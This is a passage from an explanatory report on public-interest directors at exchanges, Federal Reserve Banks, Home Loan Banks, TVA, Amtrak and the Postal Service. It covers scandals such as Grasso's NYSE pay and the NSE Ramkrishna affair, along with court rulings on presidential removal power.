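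On 27 August the exchange announced that its board had unanimously approved a new contract for Grasso, to run until May 2007. It had also paid him $139.5 million in savings, retirement benefits and deferred pay built up under earlier arrangements. Six days later the SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, wrote to McCall (SEC, 2003). He noted that he had already written to Grasso about governance in March, and asked, among other things, where the money had come from and whether the payment would affect the exchange's work as a regulator.

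The exchange made matters worse by disclosing in its answer that Grasso was entitled to about $48 million more over the next four years, which brought the total to $187.5 million. Grasso now gave up these further payments. McCall said the board remained committed to Grasso's leadership, according to a press summary in Investment Executive. Eight days later, on 17 September, the directors voted 13 to 7 to ask for his resignation, and he left.

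Some directors later said they had not understood the total value of the various plans. The exchange's new leaders commissioned an inquiry from Dan Webb, a former prosecutor, who largely supported the directors' account. He accused Grasso of deliberately keeping the board uninformed about his rising pay, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Grasso Probe Report*. Webb also found that Grasso had in effect chosen friends for the pay committee. Three of its members had warned Grasso that they were too busy to attend every meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Grasso Pay Process*. Webb estimated that Grasso was overpaid by $144.5 million to $156.7 million.

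Kenneth Langone, who had chaired the pay committee before McCall, insisted that the directors had known what they were approving. Both he and the directors who said they had been misled had their own conduct to defend. Even on Webb's account, a board full of chief executives could have asked for a one-page summary showing the total. The public directors were no more likely than the others to have asked for one. Webb also noted the board's high turnover, which makes the lapse easier to understand because directors who had joined that year would not have seen the earlier decisions.

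John Reed, a former head of Citigroup, became interim chairman. He spoke of a "malfunction of the board" and asked all but two directors to resign, according to CNN Money's *Dick Grasso's Pay* (2004). The other two had joined only recently. The new board was much smaller, and its members were independent of the exchange's management and of the brokerage firms. A separate panel of industry executives advised it. The exchange's chief regulator reported to a committee of these directors instead of to the chief executive. The exchange's members voted for the changes, and the SEC approved them in December 2003.

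New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Grasso to recover some of the money. The state's courts ended the case in 2008, partly because the exchange had since become a for-profit company, and Grasso kept his pay.

The SEC then proposed extending the model to every exchange and securities association. Only independent directors would have sat on their key committees, and each organisation would have kept regulation separate from its commercial business. The proposal would also have stopped any brokerage firm from owning and voting more than 20% of an exchange. The SEC never adopted the proposal as a general rule, though it has approved similar arrangements at individual exchanges.

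### India's National Stock Exchange

India gives public directors much more explicit powers. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, must approve each public interest director of an exchange, who serves a three-year term. Under the current rules, as published on Tax Management India, a board meeting has a quorum only if at least as many public interest directors as non-independent directors attend. A vote is also invalid if fewer public interest directors than non-independent directors take part. The public interest directors could together block any resolution by staying away or refusing to vote.

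A SEBI circular of December 2012 also required these directors to notify SEBI of important matters that might harm the market. They thus had a duty to inform the government, like the directors at the Union Pacific. The rules of that period also let SEBI remove any exchange director after a hearing.

Events at the National Stock Exchange (NSE), the country's largest, tested this design. Chitra Ramkrishna, its chief executive from April 2013, had hired Anand Subramanian as her chief strategic adviser. She was the only interviewer, and the post was not advertised. He had been earning less than 1.5 million rupees a year at a company that leased and repaired equipment. The exchange started him at 16.8 million for a four-day week, and by April 2016 his pay had reached 42.1 million, at least 28 times his old salary.

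These figures come from SEBI's *Final Order against Ms.Chitra Ramkrishna and others*, which the regulator issued in February 2022. In August 2015 the board delegated to Subramanian powers close to the chief executive's, although he was officially still a consultant. The firm that audited the exchange's compliance with company law questioned his position that October and again the following March. The head of personnel replied that the appointment did not need the board's approval, and later told SEBI that Ramkrishna had dictated the reply.

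In September 2016, after receiving complaints, SEBI told the exchange to put them before its board and report back. The order sets out what SEBI alleged happened next:

- On 21 October the board discussed the appointment and agreed that Subramanian must leave at once. The minutes did not mention the discussion.
- On 29 November the chairman told the board that Ramkrishna had been emailing confidential information about the exchange to an unknown person. The directors kept this out of the minutes too and did not tell SEBI.
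- On 2 December the board accepted Ramkrishna's resignation and put its appreciation of her on record.

SEBI did not receive the report it had requested until November 2017, after several reminders. Ramkrishna later said that her correspondent was a yogi who lived largely in the Himalayas. Forensic accountants hired by the exchange concluded that the correspondent was Subramanian.

The banking analyst Hemindra Hazari lists nine directors at the October meeting, five of them public interest directors, including the chairman and the head of the nomination committee. He calls their conduct shameful and points out that none of them objected to the gap in the minutes. According to the passage he quotes from SEBI's order, the exchange was apparently trying to conceal the discussions.

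The exchange argued that the information was too confidential and sensitive to record. This may explain why the minutes recorded so little, but not the failure to tell the regulator, SEBI. The exchange's code of conduct allowed directors to disclose information when the law required it, and SEBI had asked about this appointment.

A better point in the directors' favour is that they acted once they knew the facts. Open's *Four characters in a play scripted by an unseen hand* quotes an account by the journalists Dalal and Basu. They write that Dinesh Kanabar, the public interest director who led the nomination committee, had Ramkrishna called in and told to remove Subramanian from the building and report back within 15 minutes. The board dealt with the problem firmly and then hid it. This left SEBI unable to judge whether the problem went further, though directors who worry about an exchange's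 reputation may think that hiding such a problem protects the public.

SEBI fined Ramkrishna 30 million rupees and fined the exchange, Subramanian and Ravi Narain 20 million each, according to The Tribune. Narain, Ramkrishna's predecessor, had stayed on the board as vice-chairman and was a shareholder director. SEBI brought no charges in this case against the public interest directors who had attended the same meetings.

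Narain used this in his appeal. In *Ravi Narain Versus Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2022), the Securities Appellate Tribunal suspended the order against him while it considered the case, on condition that he deposit 5 million rupees. The tribunal thought singling him out looked arbitrary, because a board's resolution is a collective decision. This view was provisional and did not clear anyone. But if a regulator cannot fairly punish one director for the whole board's silence, and does not want to punish every director, the duty to report has little force.

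The tribunal also agreed to hear Ramkrishna's appeal. In a separate criminal case, India's Supreme Court declined in September 2026 to block her prosecution for corruption. Hindustan Times' *SC upholds sanction against NSE’s Chitra Ramakrishna* (2026) reports that she may still argue at trial that she was not a public servant because she was not performing a public duty.

### Public seats or the regulator's powers

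Public directors made up about half the board in New York and most of the October meeting in Mumbai. The industry did not outvote them in either case. The New York directors approved Grasso's contract unanimously, and nobody in Mumbai is known to have asked for fuller minutes. More public seats would probably have changed little, because the directors either did not look closely enough or preferred to keep quiet. The question of whether long service beside managers makes outsiders behave this way applies to boards more widely.

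In both cases the pressure to act came largely from the regulator. Donaldson's questions led to the disclosure of the further $48 million, and SEBI's letter brought Subramanian's appointment before the NSE's board. The SEC was also involved in almost every change to the American boards, from the three seats of 1938 to Reed's new board in 2003. Donaldson's influence on Grasso's departure came from his authority to demand answers and the publicity that followed, rather than from the SEC's power to approve rules, since Grasso's contract was not a rule and did not need the SEC's consent.

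A power to approve decisions also works only if someone asks for approval. An exchange needed SEBI's consent to change any terms of its chief executive's pay. SEBI alleged that in December 2016 the NSE's board, without seeking that consent, let Ramkrishna have 15.4 million rupees more for unused leave than the exchange's policy allowed.

Evidence from publicized cases is biased against public governors, because no scandal follows when a governor quietly talks colleagues out of a bad rule. The SEC mostly sees proposals that a board has already agreed to send, and public governors may improve them before then. That is a plausible reason to want public governors at FINRA and the MSRB, but nobody can measure this influence from the publicized cases.

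SEBI has since relied more on full-time staff. In 2025 it told exchanges to appoint one executive director for regulation, compliance and risk, and another for critical operations. Tiwari reports in *Sebi approves Sanjay Shorey, Viral Mody as NSE executive directors* that it approved the NSE's first two in May 2026. Sanjay Shorey, who is responsible for regulation, came from the Ministry of Corporate Affairs. He will see far more of the exchange's daily business than a part-time director can, but he reports to the chief executive.

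## Public directors at the Federal Reserve Banks and Federal Home Loan Banks

FINRA's board chooses its own public governors. At the regional Federal Reserve Banks, commercial banks that the Fed supervises elect half of the directors who represent the public, and a government agency appoints the other half to do the same job. Comparing the two groups helps show how much it matters who chooses public directors.

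### Nine seats in three classes

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington, twelve regional Reserve Banks, and a committee that sets interest rates. Each Reserve Bank is a corporation whose stockholders are the commercial banks in its region that belong to the system. These banks must buy the stock and cannot sell it. *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, describes how each Reserve Bank fills its nine board seats.

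| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Member banks | Member banks | Board of Governors |
| Whom they represent | Member banks | The public | The public |
| May work for a bank | Yes | No | No |
| May own bank shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on the Reserve Bank's president | Not since 2010 | Yes | Yes |

Directors serve three-year terms. Member banks vote in three groups according to size, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director, so the largest banks in a region choose their own public director. The Board of Governors names the chair from among the Class C directors, and the chair must by law have "tested banking experience". The Board can also remove a director of any class if it gives the reason in writing.

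The directors approve the Reserve Bank's budget and oversee its audits. At least every two weeks, they set the rate at which the Reserve Bank lends to commercial banks, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. Their most important decision is choosing the Reserve Bank's president, whom the Board of Governors must also approve. The presidents sit on the committee that sets American interest rates. New York's president always has a vote, and the other eleven presidents rotate through four voting seats.

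Reserve Bank staff also examine commercial banks, but they do so on behalf of the Board of Governors and report to it through their president. Directors take no part in rating or penalising a particular bank, and examiners who brief them do not name individual banks. This separation keeps Class A directors from helping to judge their own employers and competitors. The same rules apply to the public's directors, so a Class C director who suspects that examiners are too lenient with a local bank will not see the evidence.

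Directors must also keep the Reserve Bank's information confidential and stay out of party politics. If they are unhappy with management, they can complain to the Board of Governors, but they have no special right to tell anyone else.

### How the public's directors get their seats

Elections for Class B seats usually have only one candidate. Adams (2017), in *Good News for Some Banks*, studied elections between 1990 and 2009 and found that more than one candidate stood in 47 of the 149 Class A elections for which she had figures, but in only 12 of the 150 Class B elections.

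With so little competition, whoever finds the candidates has most of the influence over who is chosen. According to GAO, Reserve Bank officials usually identified and vetted Class B candidates, then passed their names to the member banks. For each vacant Class C seat, the Reserve Bank sent at least two names to the Board of Governors, which typically picked one of them. Reserve Bank managers therefore had a large part in choosing both classes of directors, who would then oversee them.

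Reserve Banks mostly looked for chief executives, sometimes through the personal contacts of existing directors. In 2010, 82 of the 108 directors were the president or chief executive of their organisation. Only two came from labour groups and five from consumer or community groups, although Congress had told Reserve Banks in 1977 to consider both when filling the public seats. Officials said people from these groups were hard to recruit because many were politically active and would have had to give that up to serve.

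Of the 91 directors who answered GAO's survey that year, at least 56 had worked in finance. The survey covered all three classes, so some of those 56 were bankers in Class A. But Adams cites a 1990 congressional study that found that 48% of Class B directors were former officers, directors or employees of banks. The law bars people who currently work for a bank from Class B seats, but it allows former bank employees.

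The directors appointed by the Board of Governors (Class C) were not noticeably more diverse than the public directors elected by the banks (Class B). Between 2006 and 2010, 64 people served in each class, including 16 women in each. Class B had 14 members of ethnic minorities and Class C had 9.

Recent appointments in Philadelphia look similar. AllMind AI's *Philadelphia Fed Announces New Members, Chair, and Deputy Chair*, a summary of the Reserve Bank's announcement for 2026, lists the chief executive of Crayola in a Class B seat and a partner in an investment firm in a Class C seat. The new chair runs a steel fabricator, and the deputy chair is an executive at a children's hospital. None of the four comes from a union or a consumer group, though four people at one Reserve Bank are too few to establish a trend.

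### Stephen Friedman's Goldman Sachs shares

The best-known conflict of interest on a Reserve Bank board involved Stephen Friedman, a Class C director appointed by the Board of Governors. When he became chairman of the New York Fed in January 2008, he was a former chairman of Goldman Sachs who still sat on its board and owned its shares. The rules permitted this because Goldman was an investment bank, which the Fed did not supervise. On 21 September 2008, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company under the Fed's supervision, which made Friedman ineligible for his seat.

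In October the New York Fed asked the Board of Governors for a waiver, without consulting its full board. It already had one vacancy, and it would have struggled to find a new chairman during the crisis. By late November it also expected to lose its president, Timothy Geithner, to the Treasury, and Friedman would lead the search for a successor. In December the New York Fed's general counsel told Friedman to treat the eligibility rules as suspended until the Board of Governors decided.

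The Board of Governors granted a one-year waiver on 21 January 2009. According to GAO, the Board did not know that Friedman had been buying more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that he bought tens of thousands. Meanwhile, the search had ended with the appointment of William Dudley, a senior New York Fed official who had been Goldman's chief economist.

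The Wall Street Journal reported the waiver and the purchases on 4 May, and Friedman resigned three days later. According to Irwin's *New York Fed Chairman Stephen Friedman resigns*, he said that staying would be a "distraction". In his resignation letter, quoted in *Stephen Friedman relinquishes post at New York Fed*, he insisted that he had complied with the rules and had stayed on only to provide continuity.

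Friedman had a reasonable defence on the rules, since he was following the general counsel's advice. The bigger failure was that a few officials settled the matter without consulting his fellow directors, who could have asked whether he still held Goldman shares or planned to buy more. The New York Fed has since required its board to discuss any waiver request first. The Board of Governors now gives directors in Friedman's position 60 days to sell their shares or resign, and they must stand aside from their duties in the meantime.

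The Class B seats had similar problems. The ban on bank officers was too narrow, like the Union Pacific's ban on owning railway shares. Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, represented the public on the New York Fed's board until he resigned shortly before his firm went bankrupt in September 2008. The ban did not apply to him because Lehman, like Goldman, was an investment bank. The chief executive of General Electric held another Class B seat. His company was one of the largest issuers of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, and the New York Fed consulted it when designing an emergency programme for that market.

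### What Congress changed, and what its auditors found

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress took away Class A directors' vote on the choice of president. Directors elected by banks had held six of the nine votes, and now hold three of six.

Congress also ordered the 2011 review. GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that had borrowed from the Fed's emergency programmes. Fifteen of them had served as Class A directors. GAO found no evidence that directors had helped decide who could borrow or on what terms, and firms with a director on a board borrowed on the same terms as other borrowers. In a letter quoted in American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed*, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke stressed that the auditors had found no "special treatment".

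That finding deserves some weight because the auditors read three years of minutes from all twelve boards and interviewed directors at each. But this evidence covers formal decisions better than informal influence. New York Fed staff spoke to some directors, as heads of large financial firms, about the emergency programmes, and minutes would not record such calls.

The auditors recommended that Reserve Banks look beyond senior executives for directors, state in their by-laws what role the board has in supervision, publish their main governance documents, and create a formal process for waivers, with public disclosure. The Board of Governors agreed with all four.

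The directors' power to choose bank presidents has since become more politically important. In December 2025 the Board of Governors unanimously reappointed the Reserve Bank presidents for five-year terms after reviews by the banks' boards (Federal Reserve Board, 2025). The economist Justin Wolfers wrote that "they just Trump-proofed the Fed" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stephen Miran, a governor who evidently agreed to the reappointments, had earlier argued that the US President should be able to dismiss governors and Reserve Bank presidents at will.

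These regional boards choose the people who cast five of the twelve votes on the rate-setting committee. A President who wants lower rates can appoint sympathetic governors as seats fall vacant, but has no direct say over those five votes. Directors elected by banks may represent the public poorly, but they give the Reserve Banks some independence from the White House, which the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac no longer have.

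### Whether banks gain from a seat

Adams tested whether investors think a Reserve Bank directorship is valuable to the director's employer. She studied 104 Class A and 58 Class B elections in which the director worked for a publicly traded company or its subsidiary. For each election, she compared the change in the company's share price between the day before and the day after with the change that the overall market's movement would predict.

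When a banker won a Class A seat, the bank's shares rose about 1% more than expected. When someone from another industry won a Class B seat, their company's shares did 0.57% worse than expected. For a bank worth $10 billion, a 1% rise is $100 million, a large gain from one executive's part-time public service. Adams found larger gains for seats at the New York Fed and during the financial crisis. She also reports that Black and Dlugosz found a similar 1% gain using more complete records for some regions.

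Most of these elections had only one candidate, so investors who followed them could have known the result once nominations closed. It is odd that prices still moved on election day, unless hardly anyone was following. That may be the case, because the Fed sent the election papers only to banks, but it also makes it harder to be sure what investors were reacting to.

Adams's evidence on directors' own share purchases is more direct. When Class A directors bought their employer's shares while serving on a Reserve Bank board, the price rose by an average of 1.4% more than expected from the day they reported the purchase to two days later. When they were not on the board, the figure was 0.1%. The gap remained when she compared purchases by the same person, which rules out the explanation that Reserve Banks simply attract shrewder investors. She found no such gap for Class B and C directors.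 Investors apparently thought bankers on these boards knew something useful, though the pattern does not prove that any of the bankers traded on confidential information.

Minutes of 263 New York Fed meetings between 2007 and mid-2013 fit this explanation. The bankers in Class A were more likely to attend when the agenda included a report on the financial sector, but the Class B directors, whom banks elect to represent the public, were not. On average, Class A directors attended 70% of full board meetings, Class B directors 60% and Class C directors 85%. However, GAO found that boards seemed to discuss the emergency programmes only after the Fed had announced them, so any advantage probably came from general information about the economy and the banking industry.

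Adams also found that banks were less likely to receive a severe penalty from the Fed while one of their executives was a director. But executives of troubled banks are unlikely to be elected, so these banks may already have had good records before their executives joined the board. She tried to correct for this statistically, using the number of institutions competing for seats in each region, and found that penalties, mainly milder ones, became more common after a bank's executive left the board. She suggests that these banks may have taken more risks because they expected lenient treatment, but says the question needs more research.

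A broader study, *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2019), found that nearly 30% of American banks had a board member who was a current or former Reserve Bank director or member of a Fed advisory council. A bank that takes more risk would normally be expected to rely less on borrowed money, so that its shareholders can absorb the losses. At connected banks this relationship was weaker, and more of the risk fell on the public safety net that protects depositors. Because the study also counts former directors and advisers, its results reflect general closeness to the Fed more than the effect of board seats. Connected banks may also differ from others in ways that would make them riskier anyway.

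There is fairly strong evidence that bankers benefit from information they get as directors, and weaker evidence that their banks are supervised more leniently. Keeping directors out of supervision can address only the leniency. Congress could address both problems by removing bankers from the boards, but the Fed would lose some of the information they provide.

### The Home Loan Banks: from appointment to election

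The Federal Home Loan Banks, created in 1932, are eleven regional lenders. Commercial banks, credit unions and insurers own them and borrow from them cheaply, mostly against mortgages. Until 2008 a typical board had 14 directors. These member institutions elected eight, and the regulator, then the Federal Housing Finance Board, appointed six to represent the public interest. At least two of the six had to come from organisations that represented consumers or communities.

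The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008, which abolished the President's seats at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also ended these appointments. Members now elect every director. GAO describes the rules that replaced the old system:

- Independent directors, who have no ties to a member, must fill at least two fifths of the seats.
- At least two of them must be public interest directors, with four or more years' experience of representing consumer or community interests in banking, credit, housing or financial protection.
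- The sitting board nominates all the independent directors after consulting its advisory council, and the members vote on them.
- Directors may serve three four-year terms in a row.

On a board of 14, two fifths means six seats, the same number that the regulator used to fill, but the regulator no longer appoints the directors who hold them. This matters most when members' interests differ from the public's. For example, each Home Loan Bank must spend at least 10% of its profits on affordable housing. A public interest director who wants to spend more is asking the members who vote in board elections to accept smaller dividends or more expensive loans. That director also needs the sitting board's nomination to win another term.

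There was a respectable argument for the change, since the members own the Home Loan Banks and lose money if the banks are badly run. It is also awkward for a regulator to criticise directors it appointed. But Congress could have avoided that conflict by giving the appointments to someone other than the regulator or the members.

The Home Loan Banks' current regulator, the FHFA, published a review of the whole system in November 2023. A year later it proposed a rule covering directors' qualifications, pay and conflicts of interest. The agency can tighten the test for who counts as a public interest director, but it would need a new Act of Congress to regain the power to appoint them.

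### Changing the vote or changing the list

Some people GAO interviewed wanted the Board of Governors to appoint the Class B directors at the Reserve Banks as well. Others suggested adding three more appointed directors to balance the six whom the banks elect. Opponents said the regions would lose influence to Washington. GAO doubted that appointing the Class B directors would make much difference, because Reserve Bank officials already found and vetted the candidates for both public classes.

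The record supports that doubt. Member banks elected Fuld and the Board of Governors appointed Friedman, and both men had conflicts of interest involving large Wall Street firms. If the regulated firms or the managers still choose the candidates, a public body with the final decision may only get to choose between two chief executives. Giving consumer groups or unions the right to nominate candidates would probably change these boards more, provided the Fed also relaxed its limits on political activity enough for those candidates to accept.

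## Appointment and removal of directors at TVA, Amtrak and the Postal Service

A government that chooses good directors may still want to remove them later. The US President appoints most of the directors of three large public enterprises: the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which produces electricity for parts of seven southern states; Amtrak, which runs long-distance passenger trains; and the Postal Service. Congress wrote different rules for each board.

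| | TVA | Amtrak | Postal Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Who appoints | President, with the Senate's consent | President and Senate fill eight; the Secretary of Transportation and Amtrak's chief executive hold the others | President and Senate choose nine governors; the postmaster general and deputy hold the others |
| Term | Five years | Five years | Seven years |
| Party balance | No rule | At most five of the eight from one party | At most five of the nine from one party |
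| Removal | At will | Law silent; the government's view is at will | For cause, but now legally doubtful |
| Who hires the chief executive | The board | The board | The nine governors |
| Quorum | Five | A majority of those in office | Six |

The law requires the government-appointed postal governors to represent the public interest, so they are also public-interest directors. At least four must also have shown that they can manage organisations with 50,000 or more employees. The President cannot directly dismiss the chief executive of TVA, Amtrak or the Postal Service, so a President who wants a new one has to work through the board.

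### Roosevelt and Arthur Morgan

Congress created TVA in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and sell cheap power, and put three full-time directors in charge. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, fell out with the other two over how to deal with private power companies, and publicly accused his fellow directors of dishonesty. In March 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt called all three to the White House and asked Morgan for his evidence. Morgan said he would give it only to a committee of Congress, and Roosevelt dismissed him.

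Morgan sued. The TVA Act let Congress remove a director by a resolution of both houses, and it required the President to remove any director who hired staff on political grounds. Morgan argued that by listing these ways to remove a director, Congress had ruled out any others. A recent precedent, *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), also supported him. In that case, the Supreme Court had held that Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, without a cause listed in the law.

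A federal appeals court rejected Morgan's case in 1940. It held that Congress would have needed clearer words to take away the President's usual power to dismiss. It also reasoned that TVA did executive work, building dams and selling electricity, unlike the FTC, which made rules and judged disputes. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

Most members of a congressional committee later found Morgan's accusations baseless, so Roosevelt was probably right about the facts. But under the ruling, he could also have dismissed a director whose accusations were true.

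### Outsourcing and pay in 2020

President Donald Trump dismissed TVA's chairman, James "Skip" Thompson, and another director, Richard Howorth, on 3 August 2020. S&P Global (2020) reported that he objected to TVA outsourcing IT jobs to foreign workers and threatened to remove more directors unless TVA quickly reversed the decision. He also criticised the pay of the chief executive, Jeff Lyash. Trump had no power to dismiss Lyash, whose managers had planned the outsourcing, so he dismissed two part-time directors instead.

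Within days Lyash and the board's new acting chairman met White House officials, and TVA withdrew the layoff notices. Trump had less success with Lyash's pay, which was $10.5 million a year by early 2025, according to the trade site Energy Central. TVA could cancel the layoffs with one highly visible announcement. Pay was slower to change because the TVA Act requires the board to base it on an annual survey of similar jobs elsewhere, and Trump left office less than six months after the dismissals.

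### The lost quorum of 2025

Lyash announced in January 2025 that he would retire. Tennessee's two Republican senators urged TVA to choose an interim chief executive "trusted by the president" before hiring anyone permanently, according to Fortune (2025). In late March Trump, now in his second term, dismissed the director Michelle Moore without giving a reason. That left five directors, exactly enough for a quorum, and on 31 March they made Don Moul, TVA's chief operating officer, the permanent chief executive.

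Trump dismissed the chairman, Joe Ritch, the next day, although Ritch's term was due to end in May. Camacho (2025) noted in *Trump fires TVA chair, leaves utility without a quorum* that TVA could no longer take formal action on major items, weeks before a vote on its long-term energy plan. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the dismissal was punishment for appointing Moul.

A third dismissal followed, and by late July the board had three members, according to TVA's *Q3 Investor Media Webcast Transcript* (2025). TVA maintained that the remaining directors could continue existing operations but could not take the company in a new direction. On 14 July the administration directed them to ask Moul to resign, according to S&P Global, but he stayed for almost another year. It is doubtful whether three directors could have formally dismissed him or appointed a successor, so Trump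 may have made it harder to get the change he wanted by breaking the quorum.

The Senate confirmed four new TVA directors in 2025, which would let the board conduct much of its business again (Alabama Daily News, *Senate confirms Randall Jones, 3 others to TVA board*, 2025). They took their seats in January 2026, about nine months after the board lost its quorum (American Public Power Association, 2026).

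The Senate's consent is meant to check the President's choices. Four of Trump's TVA nominees gave money to Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and other Republican politicians while the Senate was considering them, Bose (2026) reports in *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies*. The gifts do not prove a bargain, but they make it harder to see Blackburn's support as independent.

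### TVA under its new majority

On 11 March 2026 Trump proposed a pay limit of $500,000 for every TVA employee, which would have cut CEO Moul's pay by 90%, according to ExchangeMonitor's *TVA CEO Moul to retire this summer* (2026). *TVA president, CEO announces retirement* (Taylor, 2026) describes the proposal as a memorandum instructing the board to impose the limit. Within a month Moul said he would retire on 1 July. In November the board made Mike Skaggs, his interim replacement, permanent CEO, according to *Browns Ferry veteran Mike Skaggs named permanent CEO of TVA* (Everett, 2026).

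WKMS's *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels* (2026) compares the delayed energy plan that staff drafted in 2024 with the version that the board, now with a majority of Trump appointees, approved in August 2026. The draft allowed for 3 to 20 gigawatts of new solar power. The approved plan has 2 to 5 gigawatts of all renewables by 2040, and 7 to 26 gigawatts of new gas. TVA also abandoned its plan to close all its coal plants over the next decade. TVA (2026) defended the new plan as a way to keep electricity reliable and affordable as demand from data centres grows.

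TVA changed course after voters elected a President who openly favoured fossil fuels. Environmental groups see this as political interference in a technical plan, but people who want elected officials to control publicly owned power companies can hardly object to it in principle. The nine months in which the board could decide almost nothing are harder to defend, since the region's demand for power kept growing regardless.

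Trump is still filling seats on the board. He nominated Nelwyn Inman of Tennessee on 3 December, according to the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026).

### What happens when a board cannot meet

The Postal Service went without a quorum for far longer, from December 2014 to August 2019, because the President and Senate did not replace governors as their terms ran out. The Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025) explains that the mail kept moving because the board, just before losing its quorum, delegated its powers to an emergency committee of the remaining members.

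The last remaining Postal Service governor had left by December 2016, and the Senate confirmed no new ones until August 2018. For those twenty months, the board consisted only of the postmaster general and the deputy postmaster general, the two managers the governors are supposed to oversee. Only the governors can make some decisions, including setting the postmaster general's pay.

TVA's quorum rule helps prevent a very small group from making major decisions, but it also lets a President or Senate stop the board from acting by leaving seats empty. The Postal Service's committee avoids that problem but may leave management supervising itself. Amtrak bases its quorum on the directors in office, so vacancies alone cannot stop its board from acting. But a President could dismiss every director who disagreed with him and let the few who remained make the board's decisions.

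### When a company becomes part of the government

When Congress created Amtrak in 1970, it declared that the company was not a government agency. Michael Lebron, an artist, later arranged to rent a billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a picture attacking the Coors brewing family's support for right-wing causes, but Amtrak refused the picture as political advertising. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies, so his case depended on whether Amtrak was part of the government despite Congress's declaration.

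In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose. It set three conditions, all of which Amtrak met:

- The government creates the company by a special law.
- The company exists to pursue government aims.
- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

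Congress's declaration could settle whether Amtrak had to follow laws that Congress had written for government agencies, but it could not exempt Amtrak from the Constitution. The company therefore has to respect rights such as free speech and fair procedure when it deals with the public. Lebron still did not get his billboard, because when the case returned to the appeals court, the court held that Amtrak's ban on political advertising on the billboard was reasonable and did not favour any viewpoint.

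The third condition excludes many companies with government directors, because neither a minority of seats nor temporary control satisfies it. In *Lebron* the Court distinguished Conrail, a freight railway where the government controlled most of the board only until the company repaid enough of its debt. An appeals court applied similar reasoning to Fannie Mae in 2017.

Being part of the government can also give a company powers. A 2008 law required Amtrak and a federal agency to write punctuality standards together, and freight railways that delayed passenger trains could face penalties. The freight railways' trade association sued, arguing that Congress could not give a private company power to regulate others. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Amtrak counted as governmental here too. Besides the appointment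 of directors, the Court considered that the government owned most of Amtrak's stock, set its goals and paid it large subsidies.

Government appointment of Amtrak's directors had answered the objection that the company was private, but the freight railways then won in a lower court by arguing that Amtrak had a commercial interest in rules it was helping to write for other railways. In 2018 the same court struck out a clause that could have sent disagreements over the standards to an arbitrator, and let the standards go ahead.

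The Supreme Court did not decide in either case whether the President can dismiss Amtrak's directors. The law does not address removal, and American courts have long presumed that whoever appoints an official can also remove them. The Justice Department took that view of Amtrak's directors in 2003. A President may not need to use this power. Amtrak's chief executive, Stephen Gardner, resigned in March 2025, saying he wanted the company to keep the administration's confidence. According to news reports, the White House had asked him to leave.

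### The postal governors after *Trump v. Slaughter*

By law, the President may dismiss a postal governor only for cause, but the Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 makes that protection doubtful. In March 2025, Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse her of misconduct or neglect, although the law required such grounds for dismissal.

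The majority held that this requirement was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone else who exercises it must answer to the President, which is impossible if the President cannot dismiss them. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had supported Arthur Morgan's side in 1940. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and predicted chaos in the lower courts.

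The Court did not rule on postal governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal protections at dozens of other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". According to the majority, an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", a test that Justice Amy Coney Barrett called "a categorical rule", as quoted by Talking Points Memo. A governor who wanted to keep the protection could argue that the Postal Service mostly sells a service. Delivering a parcel for a fee does not obviously meet the majority's test. The Court also accepted that some offices created by Congress carry no executive power.

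The argument has some merit but would probably fail. The Court's main precedent, *Myers v. United States* (1926), was about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, and even Slaughter accepted that the President could dismiss an official like him. The Postal Service also has its own police, who investigate mail theft and fraud.

History does not help the Postal Service's governors either. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The *Slaughter* majority traced that tradition to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which no President fully controlled. The Post Office has no such history, since the President appointed its head until Congress reorganised it in 1970.

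Where for-cause protection survives, it gives directors a chance to answer an accusation before losing the job, which makes it harder to remove them on a pretext. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the Court found Trump's administration had not let Fed governor Lisa Cook argue her case.

### Who controls the postal board

In March 2026, five of the nine governors' seats were vacant, according to Government Executive's *Postal unions and stakeholders wary as Trump nominates little-known picks* (2026). The four remaining governors, the postmaster general and the deputy postmaster general made up exactly the six members needed for a quorum. The term of the chair, Amber McReynolds, expires on 8 December 2026, according to USPS's *Amber F. McReynolds Re-Elected Chair of the Postal Service Board of Governors* (2025). A governor may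 stay for up to a year after their term expires while waiting for a successor.

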